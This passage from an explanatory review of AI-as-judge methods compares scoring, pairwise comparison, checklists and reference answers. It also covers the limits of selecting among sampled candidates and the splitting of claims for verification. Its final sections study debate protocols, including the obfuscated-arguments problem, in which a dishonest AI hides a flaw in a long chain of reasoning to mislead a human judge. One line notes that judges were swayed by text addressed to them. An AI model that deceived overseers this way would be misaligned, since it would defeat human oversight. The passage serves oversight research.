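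In the main experiment, recovery was 21.0%. The judge found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores on its 100-point scale. Two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and two or more answers almost always shared the top score.

Landesberg then had the same judge, GPT-5, compare answers directly on 7,000 pairs whose answers it had also scored separately. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5's scores had tied although the reference scores differed. When it compared these answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and its accuracy was 78.5%. So it could often tell apart answers that it had given the same score.

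The 61.2% overstates how well comparison works on difficult choices. Of the 7,000 pairs, 500 were controls that included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which the judge almost always rejected. Picking the better of two answers is also easier than picking the best of four.

In a stricter test, judges compared all six possible pairs among four candidates, and recovery was lower with comparisons than with scores. For GPT-4.1 mini, on 100 prompts, it was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with scores. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. Comparisons also used more than twice as much text. These samples are small, and scoring with GPT-5 worked so much better than in the main experiment that the figures may not be typical. An analysis of 3,741 prompts had favoured comparisons by 51.3% to 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had verdicts on all six pairs. The large gain from comparisons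 with two candidates is well supported, but the evidence doesn't establish that it extends to four.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether a tie is the correct verdict. In the format experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, both answers were equally good, so choosing either one was a mistake. In most of Landesberg's pairs, one answer was better, so calling a tie lost information.

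*PersEvalBench* (2026) shows both effects on the same 403 pairs. Five AI judges assessed which of two answers made more appropriate use of what an assistant knew about its user. When they scored each answer separately, they favoured the right one in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9% and favoured the wrong one in about 1%. When they compared the answers directly, they chose the right one in 89.0% of pairs and the wrong one in 11.0%. Settling the ties by coin toss would have made the separate scores right about 81% of the time, so direct comparison is about 8 points more accurate when a choice must be made. But it also chose the wrong answer about ten times as often as scoring did with ties allowed, so scoring might be preferable where a person can review the ties.

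The researchers could not tell from either form whether the worse answer had used too much or too little of the user's information. Similarly, the verdict "B is better" does not show the town what to correct in report A.

A forced choice can also make a tiny difference look important. Yagubyan selected pairs of similar quality, and both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10. The average gap between paired scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet the same judges usually named a winner when they compared the answers, and on some questions the winner changed between repeats.

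A longer scale doesn't necessarily reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o give its most likely score, it tied 20% of pairs on a 99-point scale, slightly more than on a 9-point one. Having the judge explain itself first could lower accuracy, because it then put nearly all its probability on one score. For the small Llama model, the accuracy of probability-weighted averages fell by more than six points.

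Breaking ties doesn't guarantee better choices either. In a pilot with 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five repeated scores for each answer. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant overall difference between scoring replies and comparing them. Many of the judges gave every reply the same score, so their scores could not be used to rank the replies. Qwen 2.5 72B varied its scores, and its coherence scores agreed with the reference labels better than its coherence comparisons did (0.353 against 0.245, where 0 is chance agreement).

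The purpose of the verdict matters too. Anand wanted to rank whole AI systems over many questions, which is easier than choosing between two answers to one question. The reliability of such a ranking, when a single judge scores the systems on an unlimited number of questions, is

reliability = S / (S + J)

Here S is the variation between systems that judges agree on, and J is the variation caused by individual judges favouring particular systems. If S is four times J, reliability can't exceed 0.8. Asking more questions doesn't raise this limit, because the judge favours the same systems on all of them. With current judges, the limit for scoring ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across four sets of questions. For comparisons in both orders it was 0.986, so one judge was enough.

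That is strong evidence that comparisons give a repeatable ranking of systems, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right. If all the judges prefer an assertive tone, they agree with one another, and the formula counts their shared bias as a difference between systems. Comparison can therefore be more reliable in Anand's experiments and also easier to mislead in those of Tripathi and colleagues.

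### Judges that can only pick an answer

Subramanian tested 14 typed-decision models, which read a text and a question and return a probability for each permitted answer, such as yes or no, A or B, or a score. They can't write an explanation, so every judgment has to be posed as a narrow question. This makes them cheap enough to run on thousands of outputs.

The experiments compared several ways of asking:

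- *Choice.* The model sees two answers and picks A or B, in both orders.
- *Checklist.* The model sees one answer at a time and responds to six general yes-or-no questions, plus three to six that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for that task without solving it.
- *Reference answer.* GPT-5.6 solves the task first, and the model decides whether an answer's conclusion agrees with that solution.

With choices, accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 66.6% to 84.6%. Checklists mainly helped the weaker models. On LLMBar, they raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 8.1 to 17.2 points, while the five strongest models did not improve significantly. This fits the earlier results from Jeong and colleagues, where judging answers separately helped GPT-3.5 Turbo much more than GPT-4o. A strong judge may already check the important requirements when it compares two answers.

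Reference answers made a larger difference. They raised the accuracy of 11 of the 14 models to between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 when it reasoned and judged the pairs itself (93.1%). They also reduced the influence of style. On another benchmark, Kev-4B, the weakest of the 14 models when given choices, was 26.0 points less accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. Scoring answers separately reduced that gap to 12.2 points, and a reference answer removed it.

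The reference is itself a free-form answer, written by GPT-5.6, a stronger model that had to solve the problem. The weak judge only checks for a match, so GPT-5.6 does the hard part, as the sceptics would predict. If GPT-5.6 gets the problem wrong, the judge will tend to reject correct answers. Using a reference still saves money, because one reference can serve many candidates. For problems with sixteen candidates, writing one reference and having a decision model called Jev check them all cost about a sixteenth as much as having GPT-5.6 reason about each candidate.

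A reference answer also works well only when the task has one correct answer. On tasks that test whether an answer follows precise instructions, Kev-4B was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist. On RewardBench 2 as a whole, where the judge picks the best of four answers to varied requests, 11 of the 14 models did worse with references than with checklists. Some judges were also swayed when an answer contained text addressed to them.

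### When each form works better

Comparison works better when someone has to choose between two candidates, one is probably better, and the judge is strong enough to look past their style. It also suits rankings of systems over many questions. The judge should see the two candidates in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order should not count.

Separate scores are better when the candidates may be equally good, when one may have been written to impress, or when a wrong choice would do more harm than a tie. They work only if the judge uses enough of the scale to tell candidates apart, which researchers can check by counting ties on a small sample. Having the judge assess each candidate separately before comparing them is a reasonable compromise for adversarial cases, though it slightly reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy on ordinary ones.

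Checklists suit weak judges and tasks whose requirements someone can write down. A reference answer is better if the task has a single correct answer that someone can produce. For the flood report, the reference answer would be the engineer's own recommendation, and if the town had that, it would have little need for the official to compare drafts.

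## Is a good answer among the candidates, and can the judge find it?

An official choosing among flood reports can pick a bad one for three reasons. All the reports may be bad. One may be sound, but she may have no evidence that distinguishes it from the rest. Or she may have that evidence and use it poorly.

If the survey exists only on paper in the county archive, every report will omit it. If one report says the ground is unstable and another says it is firm, and neither gives a source, she can't tell which to believe. If one report quotes the survey, she may still prefer a tidier report.

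A better writer would help in the first case, better evidence in the second, and a better judge in the third. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of these the town needs. Landesberg's recovery measure, for instance, shows how much of the possible benefit a judge missed, but not why.

### Separating the causes

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* separates the three causes on programming tasks. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote 500 programs for each task, along with tests to help choose among them. A selection rule called CodeT ran every program on those tests, grouped programs that behaved alike, and picked one program. Separate tests then checked whether that program was correct.

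They also calculated the best result possible from the same test results. No rule that sees only these results can tell a correct program from a faulty one that passes and fails exactly the same tests. The calculation therefore used a hypothetical selector that always chooses the best pattern of passes and failures but can't distinguish programs that share it. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, CodeT solved 26.3% of tasks, and the hypothetical selector would have solved 34.0%. For 57% of tasks, none of the 500 programs was correct.

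The table divides up all the tasks in this way for four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Correct pick | Rule used the tests poorly | Tests could not separate programs | No correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |

On LiveCodeBench, even a perfect judge would fail on most tasks, because none of the candidate programs was correct. With 50 programs per task, at least one was correct on 37% of tasks, and with 500 this rose only to 43%. A model twice the size reached 43% with 50 programs per task.

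On BigCodeBench, weak evidence accounted for much more of the lost accuracy. Using a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, to write the tests changed accuracy by about one point at most on the two easier benchmarks. Outside tests helped far more. With 50 programs per task from a compressed version of the small model, BigCodeBench's own tests led to a correct pick on 67.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for tests the model wrote.

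The column for poor use of the tests probably overstates how much of the shortfall the rule causes, because it compares the rule with an imagined selector that always picks the best pattern. If half the programs behave one way and half another, a real rule may have no basis for choosing between them.

A judge can also do badly when it has good evidence. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Qatar as the host of the 2022 World Cup, then calls Dubai its capital. A judge may score the reasoning highly because it reads fluently, even though any document about Qatar contradicts the claim about Dubai.

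In their experiment, a small reasoning model was given the relevant documents and chose among four candidate answers. Over 300 questions, it scored only a third of a point higher than a majority vote. On a separate set of 30, it got three right, compared with six for the vote and four for always taking the first candidate. Thirty questions are too few to show that the model is worse than a vote, but neither result suggests that it made much use of the documents.

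### The ceiling set by an imperfect judge

When good candidates do exist, a judge's mistakes limit how much more sampling can help. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the probability that the judge accepts a correct one, and f the probability that she accepts a wrong one. A candidate is then correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is

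P(correct | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 10% of flood reports are sound, and the official accepts 90% of sound reports and 10% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 reports, she accepts 90 of the 100 sound ones and 90 of the 900 unsound ones, so half of the reports she accepts are sound. With 10,000 reports, she would accept 900 of each, and the share would still be half.

More reports only make it likelier that she accepts something. If she picks at random among the reports she accepts, and finding none acceptable counts as a failure, her chance of success with N reports is

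P(success) = P(correct | accepted) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the probability that she accepts any one report, here 18%.

| Number of reports | Chance that at least one is sound | Chance that she picks a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Writing the formula as odds shows what would raise the ceiling:

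odds that an accepted candidate is correct = (p / (1 − p)) × (t / f)

If the official accepted every sound report, the ceiling would rise only from 50% to 53%. If she accepted 1% of the unsound ones instead of 10%, it would rise to 91%. When most candidates are bad, rejecting bad ones matters far more than recognising every good one. If she accepts sound and unsound reports at the same rate (t = f), as happens when the missing survey is the only flaw, she does no better than picking at random.

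*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves these formulas assuming that candidates for the same task are independent. The formulas apply to one task at a time, and using an average over many tasks in them can mislead. On one mathematics benchmark, Llama-3-8B's attempts succeeded 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

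A judge who picks the highest-scoring candidate has a different limit on accuracy, which is how often candidates with the very highest scores are correct. This method can be more or less accurate than choosing among accepted candidates. On the competition problems in MATH-500, picking the candidate with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject verdicts from AI judges. On the science questions in GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge's verdict.

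The rate of false approvals also depends on which model wrote the candidates. On HumanEval, the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, which makes fewer mistakes. A town that measured its official's error rate on reports from an older AI would therefore need to measure it again for a new one. With reward models, the researchers found a similar effect for 16 of 19 models, but it disappeared when they reset the pass mark for each writer, which isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests.

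*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* measures how quickly grading mistakes reduce the benefit of selection. The researcher took the 32 GSM8K solutions per problem that the format-only verifier had chosen from and reversed a random share of a perfect grader's verdicts on them.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
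| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| One solution, no selection | 20.9% |

The grader did worse than a majority vote once 30% of its verdicts were wrong. For a 10% error rate and the average share of correct solutions (20.9%), the formula gives a ceiling of 70%, well above the measured 53.1%. Much of the difference comes from variation in difficulty, since 23% of the problems had no correct solution among the candidates.

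### Mistakes that judges and candidates share

Asking several judges would cancel out most random reversals, but real judges often make the same mistakes. In the data that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses, eight AI judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

Adding judges can then make the results worse. Suppose 60% of unsound reports are convincing, and 75% of judges accept each of these, while only 5% accept each of the others. A single judge accepts 47% of the unsound reports. A very large panel deciding by majority accepts all the convincing ones and none of the others, so it accepts 60%. If 40% of all reports are sound, and the single judge and the panel each accept 90% of those, the ceiling (the share of accepted reports that are sound) falls from 56% to 50%.

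A panel lowers the ceiling when it increases false approvals by a larger factor than correct approvals. Switching from one AI judge to a majority of nine verdicts lowered the ceiling on 61% of MATH-500 problems, though the average ceiling barely moved. But on GPQA, the majority accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers, and the share of questions with a correct final pick rose by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. So a town would have to test a panel before relying on it.

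The models that write the candidates share mistakes too. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B come from different companies, but their success rates on individual mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80. On 38 of the 128 problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, drawing candidates from both would have gained about five points, but it gained only 1.6. Similarly, of 500 real software faults, 26 were fixed by none of the 175 coding systems that had attempted them.

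Agreement among candidates is strong evidence only when their mistakes are independent. Suppose the wall and the storage basin are equally likely to be the right choice. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, five votes for the wall raise the probability that the wall is right from 50% to about 99%. But an AI that can't reach the survey would recommend the wall in all five of its reports whether or not the ground was stable, so their agreement leaves the probability at 50%.

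A majority vote would also discard a sixth report that did find the survey. Asking the AI to check its own reports may not help either, because in one test in *Selecting or Solving?*, a model choosing among its own answers agreed with their majority vote 95.1% of the time.

### Picking an answer or solving the problem

A judge may beat the majority vote by working out the answer herself and choosing the candidate that matches it. An engineer could judge the flood reports this way, but the official can't. So the success of judges who can work out the answer themselves is weak evidence that the official would succeed.

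*Selecting or Solving?* separates the two abilities using multiple-choice questions about long videos. The model Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times. A second model, the verifier, saw frames from the video and chose among the candidate answers. The researchers then gave the same verifier the question and the frames without the candidates, and calculated

selection increment = accuracy with the candidates − accuracy without them

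The table shows five verifiers on Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 questions with six options each. A majority vote over the eight answers scored 58.9%, and coverage was 78.8%.

| Verifier | Without candidates | With candidates | Selection increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 |
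| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 |

Phi-3.5, the weakest verifier, gained the most from the candidates but still finished seven points below the vote. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse beat the vote, and they gained the least from the candidates. On another benchmark, TempCompass, Muse beat the vote by almost eight points (87.2% against 79.2%) when it was given the candidates. It scored about one point higher without them, so it would have been better to let Muse answer the questions itself.

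A verifier may also name an option that none of the eight answers chose, and ordinary scoring counts this as successful selection if the option is right. When the researchers gave credit only for options that at least one of the eight answers had chosen, Muse's score on TempCompass fell from 87.2% to 83.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the vote on Video-Holmes shrank from 3.1 points to 1.8, too little for the researchers to claim that it selects better than a vote.

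The same question arises for a remedy that Zhang, Goel and Ahmad propose for unreliable judges. They limit when a judge may overrule the majority, and accuracy on 500 school mathematics problems rose from 56.8% with the unrestricted judge to 58.2%. But on those problems the judge works out its own answer, and the procedure returns that answer if it passes a check, so the improvement comes from solving the problems. On the questions with documents, the judge's choice could replace the majority's only if it appeared word for word in the documents and the majority's did not. Accuracy on these questions rose from 15.7% to 17.3%, though the judge could still supply its own answer when neither its choice nor the majority's appeared in the documents.

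Phi-3.5 is closest to the official's position because it can't solve most of the problems itself. It also tended to choose the first option. On one set of 500 questions, it picked option A up to eight points more often than A was correct. Stronger verifiers didn't show this bias. An official with little else to go on might likewise favour the report at the top of the pile.

### When every option is wrong

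A judge's confidence might show the town when no report is good enough. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested this by giving three decision models, like those Subramanian used as judges, lists with every correct option removed. The models had to choose a software tool for a request, a passage that answers a question, or the article of the European Convention on Human Rights that a government had violated.

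On lists of ten options with no correct one, the average probability models gave their top choice ranged from 49% to 87%, depending on the model and task. A model with no reason to prefer any option could give each one 10%. On lists with exactly one correct option, the same models' confidence had differed from their accuracy by only 1 to 14 points on average. A model's confidence can therefore be reliable when a good option exists but misleading when none does. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused many of the lists, and its averages cover only those it answered.

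Adding "none of the above" fixed the problem when the wrong options were obviously irrelevant. When the options were drawn at random from other questions, the models picked "none" at least 93% of the time. With the original wrong passages, which covered similar subjects, they picked it 79% to 88% of the time. In court cases where the government had violated none of the listed articles, they picked it only 7% to 37% of the time.

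Twenty well-written flood reports are more like the court cases than the random lists, because they all look relevant. The option to reject them all is still worth including, but if the official doesn't use it, that is only weak evidence that at least one report is sound.

### When "correct" is a matter of degree

All these experiments used tasks with checkable answers: programs with tests, mathematics problems with known solutions, and other questions with answer keys or labelled options. A flood report, by contrast, can be sound on costs, weak on construction risks and adequate overall.

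The share of good candidates then depends on the standard. Suppose the engineer gives five reports marks of 8, 6, 6, 5 and 3 out of ten. One in five is good if the pass mark is 7, and four in five are if it is 5. For a judge who accepts 90% of good reports and 10% of bad ones, the ceiling is 69% under the strict standard and 97% under the lenient one. In practice the judge's error rates would also change with the standard, because reports just below the pass mark are the hardest to reject.

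Some mistakes are also less serious than others. Choosing a report marked 6 when one marked 8 was available does little harm, but choosing the one marked 3 could put the wall on unstable ground. Average quality, which Landesberg's measure uses, reflects this difference better than a count of correct picks.

Several reports may also be equally good, and then a judge's confidence in one of them means little. Munot gave the decision models five identical copies of a correct option. Each copy should have received 20%, but the average gap between the highest and lowest ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points. Two of the three models usually picked whichever copy came first.

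Finally, the parts of the best answer may be spread across several candidates. One report might cite the survey but get the costs wrong, while another gets the costs right but omits the survey. Neither is good enough to send to the council, but an editor could combine them into a sound report. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* suggests combining candidates as a direction for future work. The official would then need to judge the combined report, which was not among the original candidates.

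The three causes still apply to free-form reports, but it takes an expert to tell which one is responsible. The engineer could read all twenty reports for a few past decisions. If none of them discusses the ground, the AI needs access to better records. If some do but the official can't check what they say, she needs the survey. If she has the survey and still picks the wrong report, the town needs a different judge.

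## Do correct claims add up to a correct whole?

Every claim in the flood report is true, but the report still misleads the council because it omits the survey. Splitting a report into claims can cause further problems, because it turns an argument into a list of separate statements. Defenders of splitting reply that judges miss so much in whole texts that checking a list is still better. Experiments support this under some conditions but not others, and theorists have worked out which arguments a judge can safely check in pieces.

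### What a list of claims loses

Splitting a report into claims can remove a condition that a claim depends on. Suppose a sentence in the flood report reads "The wall will protect 700 houses if the council also raises the bridge". A careless split shortens this to "The wall will protect 700 houses". The official finds 700 houses behind the wall in the property register and marks the claim true, although it no longer includes the condition about the bridge.

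Checking the parts of one claim against different documents causes a related problem, which *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) calls patchwork aggregation. Take the claim "The 2007 flood damaged 300 houses". One document confirms that there was a flood in 2007, and another describes a 1998 flood that damaged 300 houses. Each part of the claim has support, but neither document supports the whole claim.

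Relations between facts can disappear too. The report might state that the 2007 flood was worse than the one in 1998 because the council had filled in an old drainage channel. Splitting this could give two true claims, one about the floods and one about the channel, and nobody would check whether filling in the channel made the 2007 flood worse. To prevent this, the model in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists causes, comparisons, time order and similar relations before it splits a sentence. Huang's proposed completeness test could detect the loss. It merges the claims and estimates the probability that they imply the original sentence, which should be low here because the two claims don't imply a cause.

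A list also gives every claim the same weight. The report may praise the wall for three pages and mention in half a sentence that building it would close the hospital road for a year. Splitting the report can help, because the warning gets its own line, but that line then looks no more important than the one about the colour of the bricks. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) tries to restore emphasis in answers about veterinary medicine by rating how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong. Veterinary students and practitioners agreed less on these harm ratings (0.46) than on whether the cited sources supported a claim (0.62), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

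The step from the claims to the conclusion is harder to put on a list. Suppose the report argues that the town should build the wall because it costs less per house than the storage basin. The official can check both costs, but the recommendation also depends on the assumptions that cost per house matters most and that nothing else rules out the wall. She could add the claim "If the other claims are true, the town should build the wall." But judging that claim would mean judging the recommendation, which is the task that splitting the report into claims was supposed to make easier.

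Finally, a list of a report's claims leaves out whatever the report omits. Some omissions are visible to anyone who has the original question. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI's report on how countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas became developed after the Second World War. The report covered West Germany and Japan in depth but barely mentioned the Americas. Other omissions are visible only in the AI's search record. One AI research agent found an experiment that bore directly on its question, but its answer gave only a broad conclusion and did not highlight the result. A search record would expose the flood report's omission only if the AI had found the survey and left it out.

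### Does splitting make verdicts more accurate?

Early experiments found no consistent benefit from splitting claims into smaller facts. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared judging claims whole with splitting each one into two to four facts and accepting the claim only if a document supported every fact. Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's results, while smaller specialised checkers sometimes did better and sometimes worse. Splitting also cost two to four times as much. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner and colleagues, 2024) found that a text's FActScore, the share of its facts that have support, depends on the method used to split it. A method that produced a higher score did not necessarily split the text better.

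In *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2025), Hu, Long and Wang examined when splitting helps and when it hurts. According to Magomere and colleagues' summary, too much splitting loses context and adds noise, making it harder to find the right evidence and reach the right verdict. In one result they reproduce, long chatbot answers were split into an average of 73 claims each, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported texts) was 50.2%, about the same as guessing.

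Dey and Collomosse show how much the method of splitting a claim matters. They asked small open models whether given evidence supported a claim. In one version, the model judged the claim whole. In a second, it filled in slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, found evidence for each slot that applied, and combined the results. In a third, it did the same and then checked its verdict against the full claim. Dey and Collomosse also tried free splitting, which divides a claim into however many facts it contains. The table shows accuracy on FEVER, whose short claims usually need one passage of evidence, and on 5PILS, whose claims draw on several documents.

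| Model and dataset | Whole claim | Slots | Slots, then full claim | Free splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, FEVER | 88.7% | 61.1% | 78.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, FEVER | 88.2% | 64.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Gemma2-9B, 5PILS | 74.8% | 66.2% | 69.9% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, 5PILS | 71.8% | 71.1% | 74.3% | 66.5% |

Slots lowered accuracy by up to 27.6 points, with the largest losses on the short claims. A fragment such as "in 2007" is too vague to judge alone, and mistakes about fragments carry over into the combined verdict. Checking against the full claim recovered about half the lost accuracy. Free splitting avoided the large losses, but across two models and four datasets it beat judging the whole claim four times and did worse four times, with differences ranging from 4.6 points better to 5.3 points worse.

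A model can reach the right verdict but cite evidence that doesn't establish it, so accuracy doesn't measure everything that splitting changes. On a dataset called DP, Llama 3.1 8B was right 67.4% of the time when it judged claims whole, but an automatic check found that only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts cited text that implied the claim. With slots, that share rose to 72.5% while accuracy fell to 51.4%. An official who plans to read the cited evidence herself might accept some loss of accuracy for better citations, though 16 points is a large drop.

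Splitting also depends on the right evidence for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports experiments in which splitting improved verdicts only when every part came with its own matching evidence. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting brought no improvement on two datasets and could make the verdicts worse. The official would therefore need the contractor's estimate for the claim about cost and the river records for the claim about flood heights. Giving her the council's entire file with every claim might be no better than letting her judge the report whole.

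The number of claims also matters. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that AI checkers did not perform best on the most finely split claims, and introduces a method that learns how far to split. Magomere and colleagues compared this method with others on six sets of texts. The 2025 method produced an average of 1.7 claims per text and reached a balanced accuracy of 64.7%. FActScore's method produced 22.9 claims and reached 64.3%. Magomere and colleagues' own method, which they trained to suit the checker, produced 8.1 claims and reached 71.4%. The methods also used different models and instructions, so the number of claims explains only part of the difference. The comparison didn't include unsplit texts, so it can't show that splitting a text into eight claims is better than leaving it whole.

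The longest texts were chatbot answers, which the researchers' own method split into about 31 claims each. Even the best methods did little better than guessing on these. The method that produced the fewest claims recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. The researchers suggest that when a claim combines several facts, a search for evidence is less likely to find the document that contradicts one of them. Their own method recognised 61% of the supported answers and 50% of the unsupported ones. A 1,500-word flood report is more like these answers than like the single sentences in FEVER.

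Kartáč and colleagues provide the best evidence that faults in splitting text into claims can be harmless. They inspected 120 short passages from answers to veterinary questions, along with the claims a model had extracted from them. Eleven splits had faults. Five changed the meaning slightly, three failed to separate facts, two contained unclear references and one produced uninformative claims. When the researchers corrected these splits by hand and rescored the passages on the same scale of 0 to 1, the scores changed by an average of 0.07 for the eleven passages, or 0.006 across all 120.

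Good conditions probably contributed to this result. Most passages were about a sentence long, each came with quotations from its sources, and the model that split them could see the preceding text. The test also measured only whether faulty splits change the score, not whether the score matches an expert's opinion of the whole answer, which the experts in the study never gave. The researchers calculated the human scores from verdicts on the same claims, so anything missing from the list of claims was missing from those scores too. The method also ignores omissions, as Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge.

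### Planted faults in research reports

To find out what judges miss in longer work, Wang, He and colleagues planted faults in the output of AI research agents. An AI editor changed one step in an agent's record of its work or one passage in its report, and two annotators confirmed that the change introduced the intended fault. This produced 472 pairs of an original and a faulty copy. AI judges scored each version separately and succeeded if they gave the original a higher score.

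Judges that read the whole record or report did badly. The best of 14 models succeeded on 45.7% of faults in reasoning, 54.5% in the use of search tools and 47.5% in reports. A tie also counted as a failure, so these figures don't mean that judges usually preferred the faulty version. One changed sentence in a long report may not lower its score from four to three.

Four of the models also judged only the changed step or passage. In all 16 comparisons, this fine-grained judging beat holistic judging, in which the judge reads everything. For reports marked against a rubric, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%.

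This comparison favours fine-grained judging because the researchers gave the judge the step or passage that contained the fault. An official with forty passages would have to judge all of them and might wrongly mark down several sound ones. The judges of single steps also saw every earlier step, so they had far more context than someone checking an isolated claim.

Holistic judging was more likely to miss faults confined to one place, such as clumsy writing, conclusions without evidence and passages that had lost important detail. It also missed agents that kept repeating similar searches. Fine-grained judging was more likely to miss faults that depend on the purpose of the whole, such as shallow reflection, where an agent summarises its findings without noticing gaps or changing its plan. Another was drifting off topic. For example, in a report on what drives Ethiopian universities to adopt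 digital technology, the editor replaced a sentence about the readiness of institutions with one about the design of teaching software. The new sentence reads well by itself but doesn't answer the question.

The study's introduction gives a different account, in which fine-grained judging helps most with large structural faults that a judge must trace across several stages. The evidence that fine-grained judging finds more planted faults is therefore stronger than the evidence about which kinds of fault each method finds best.

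Fine-grained judges noticed missing detail, but the planted omissions had left traces in the text. In one pair, the editor had cut an explanation of how an investment model combines market data with an investor's opinions down to a vague summary. A judge can tell that such a passage is thin, but the flood report never discusses the ground at all, so it has no thin passage to notice.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

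In the debate over how many houses the wall protects, the opponent could lead the official to the mistake because it knew which half of the list had the wrong total. Sometimes neither side knows where the mistake is.

Suppose an AI uses a chain of 1,000 calculations to argue that the wall will stand for a century. Every calculation looks reasonable, but one is wrong, and even the AI may not know which. Its opponent has good evidence that the wall will fail, so it knows the chain contains a mistake. If the opponent picks a calculation at random for the official to check, it has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. It could instead tell her that the chain must contain a mistake, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound chain, so she would learn nothing.

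Small risks of error also accumulate over a chain this long. If each of the 1,000 calculations is 99.9% likely to be right and the mistakes are independent, there is only about a 37% chance that all of them are right. The official could therefore be almost certain of any step she looked at, even though the conclusion was more likely false than true.

Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls it a major obstacle for the theory of debate, because a dishonest AI can produce such an argument with little effort, while its opponent can't refute it with a reasonable amount of work. Doubly-efficient debate gave guarantees despite this problem, but only for a limited class of questions.

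Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, covers more questions. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The estimator can therefore express doubt without locating the flaw. The method works for questions whose decompositions are stable, meaning that small errors in the parts don't overturn the conclusion.

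According to Li and colleagues, its guarantee has two weaknesses. It holds only on average over many questions, so the AIs may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Also, the estimator can beat any dishonest prover, but the strategy it needs may depend in a complicated way on what that prover does, which makes training harder.

### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

Li and colleagues propose a protocol that removes both weaknesses for the same class of questions. Its two AIs, Alice and Bob, first agree on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote.

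1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states whether each one is true. Her answers must imply the original claim under the agreed rule.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in her answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to split that one.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

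Bob can pick a sub-claim to challenge at random, without knowing which one is false. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a modelling assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice claims that 66 do. If the true number is below 50, at least 17 of her 66 answers are wrong, so Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking a wrong one. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, one wrong answer is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance may be as low as 2%.

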